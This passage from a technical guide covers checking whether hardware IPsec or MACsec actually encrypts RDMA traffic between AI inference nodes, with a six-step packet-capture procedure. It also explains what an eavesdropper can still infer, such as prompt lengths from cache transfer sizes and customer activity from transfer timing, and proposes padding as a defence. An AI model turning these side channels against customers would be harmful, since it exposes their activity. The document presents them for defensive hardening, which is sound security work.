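In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a user connected two servers through a switch and copied one port's traffic to a third machine. With IPsec running in software on the hosts, the third machine received encrypted packets. After the user moved IPsec to the BlueField-3 cards, it received unencrypted RoCE packets, and an RDMA speed test ran at less than 10% of the link's speed. The user had expected traffic to be either encrypted and slow or unencrypted and fast. A drop in speed therefore doesn't prove that encryption is on. NVIDIA's support staff replied that the lack of encrypted packets meant the card hadn't taken over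 the IPsec processing.

The failure in *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX* would be easier to miss. The user saw encrypted packets when testing with iperf, a common tool that sends ordinary network traffic, but RoCE traffic between the same machines was unencrypted. NVIDIA's support staff mentioned a bug in its driver's IPsec support, fixed in version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, and suggested updating. The user was running version 6.1.37 and didn't report back, so it isn't clear that the bug was the cause.

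Diamond's check would also have missed this failure. Diamond put a third card on the path between the two machines, sent a ping packet containing the words "Hello World" and confirmed that the capture showed only scrambled text. But ping packets travel through the operating system, and a check for RDMA encryption has to send its test data over RDMA.

### The checking procedure

The operator should run these checks on nodes that hold only made-up data, because the capture may expose everything they send. For IPsec, the best place to capture is a mirrored port on the switch. For MACsec, the operator needs a tap on the cable, because the switch decrypts the traffic and a mirrored port may show readable packets even when encryption is working. A capture on the node itself can also show readable packets, because the network card encrypts them after the node hands them over.

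Standard tools can inspect RoCE traffic packet by packet (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), but they may not keep up at full speed. Diamond's capture program dropped most packets, so checks of packet contents should use a slow, steady transfer.

1. **Test the capture.** With encryption off, fill a block of memory with a repeated phrase, send it to the other node over RDMA and find the phrase in the capture. If it isn't there, the capture is looking in the wrong place and the later checks will mean nothing.
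2. **Turn encryption on and send the phrase again.** It should no longer appear. With IPsec, the capture should contain packets marked ESP, IPsec's encrypted format, and none addressed to UDP port 4791, which RoCE uses.
3. **Send a block of zeros.** The encrypted data should look random. If the same 16 bytes keep repeating, the card is using ECB or something equally weak.
4. **Remove the sender's key during a transfer.** The transfer should stop, and no plain RoCE packets should appear. Then restore the key and send plain RoCE packets to the receiver from a machine that has no key. The receiver should drop them.
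5. **Replace the keys while the links are fully loaded.** Transfers should continue, with no plain packets and no long gap.
6. **Restart both nodes and repeat steps 2 to 4.** A node may send plain traffic in the moments before its keys load.

In step 4, the operator should remove only the key. Linux stores IPsec keys separately from the rules that determine which traffic to encrypt, and deleting the rule as well allows the machine to send and receive that traffic unencrypted. Extreme Networks describes the right behaviour for MACsec, in which a port blocks all traffic until both ends have authenticated.

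Step 5 matters because some key changes fail only under load. Keysight (2021) tested three early MACsec devices from large equipment makers. One lost packets for about 18 seconds during a key change, which on the example cluster would probably break RDMA connections and leave users waiting. Another, under stress, sent traffic to a port in a different key group. Keysight sells equipment for such tests and didn't name the devices, and newer products may well do better. The misdirected traffic is still a good reason to capture packets on a port that should receive none.

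Operators need to repeat the whole procedure after any update to the drivers, firmware, kernel or switch software, since any of these can change whether the card encrypts RoCE. Between tests, an operator who uses IPsec can have the switch drop all packets addressed to UDP port 4791. IPsec hides that port number, so the rule blocks only unencrypted RoCE. If encryption silently fails, the result is an outage, which is much easier to notice. This rule doesn't work with MACsec, because the switch decrypts the traffic and sees the port number on every packet.

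### What an observer can still learn

Encryption hides what the nodes send, but not that they are communicating. IPsec between two network cards leaves the nodes' IP addresses readable because the switches need them. MACsec hides the IP addresses from someone who taps the cable but leaves the MAC addresses visible, as Rambus explains. With either one, an observer can see which prefill node communicates with which decode node, and how often.

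An observer can estimate a prompt's length quite precisely from the size of its cache transfer. In the running example, each token adds 25,600 bytes, or a little over six full packets, to the part of the cache that crosses any one cable. If the serving software sends caches in blocks of 16 tokens, an observer tapping one cable can work out the prompt's length to the nearest 16 tokens. The observer needs to know the model's layout, which is public for many models.

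An observer can learn more from the timing of transfers. A decode node that already holds most of a conversation needs only the new part, so a series of small transfers suggests that someone is continuing an earlier chat. An observer who can also see requests arriving at the gateway might match them to cache transfers and work out which node is serving a particular customer. A burst of 400 GB from storage suggests that the operator has loaded a new model.

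Encrypted answers can also leak information on their way to the user. If the server sends each token in its own message, an eavesdropper can estimate the token's length fairly well from the message's size. Sending tokens in small batches makes this harder and also saves bandwidth under an outbound cap.

The operator can hide prompt lengths with fairly little extra traffic by padding each cache. Rounding up to the next 1,000 tokens would add about 100 MB on average, or 2 ms through one port. A prompt of 9,100 tokens would then look the same as one of 9,900. Hiding when the nodes communicate takes much more traffic, because they would have to send dummy data whenever they had nothing real to send. Few inference services need to go that far, but padding may be worthwhile if customers would be harmed by an outsider learning when they were working and how long their documents were.
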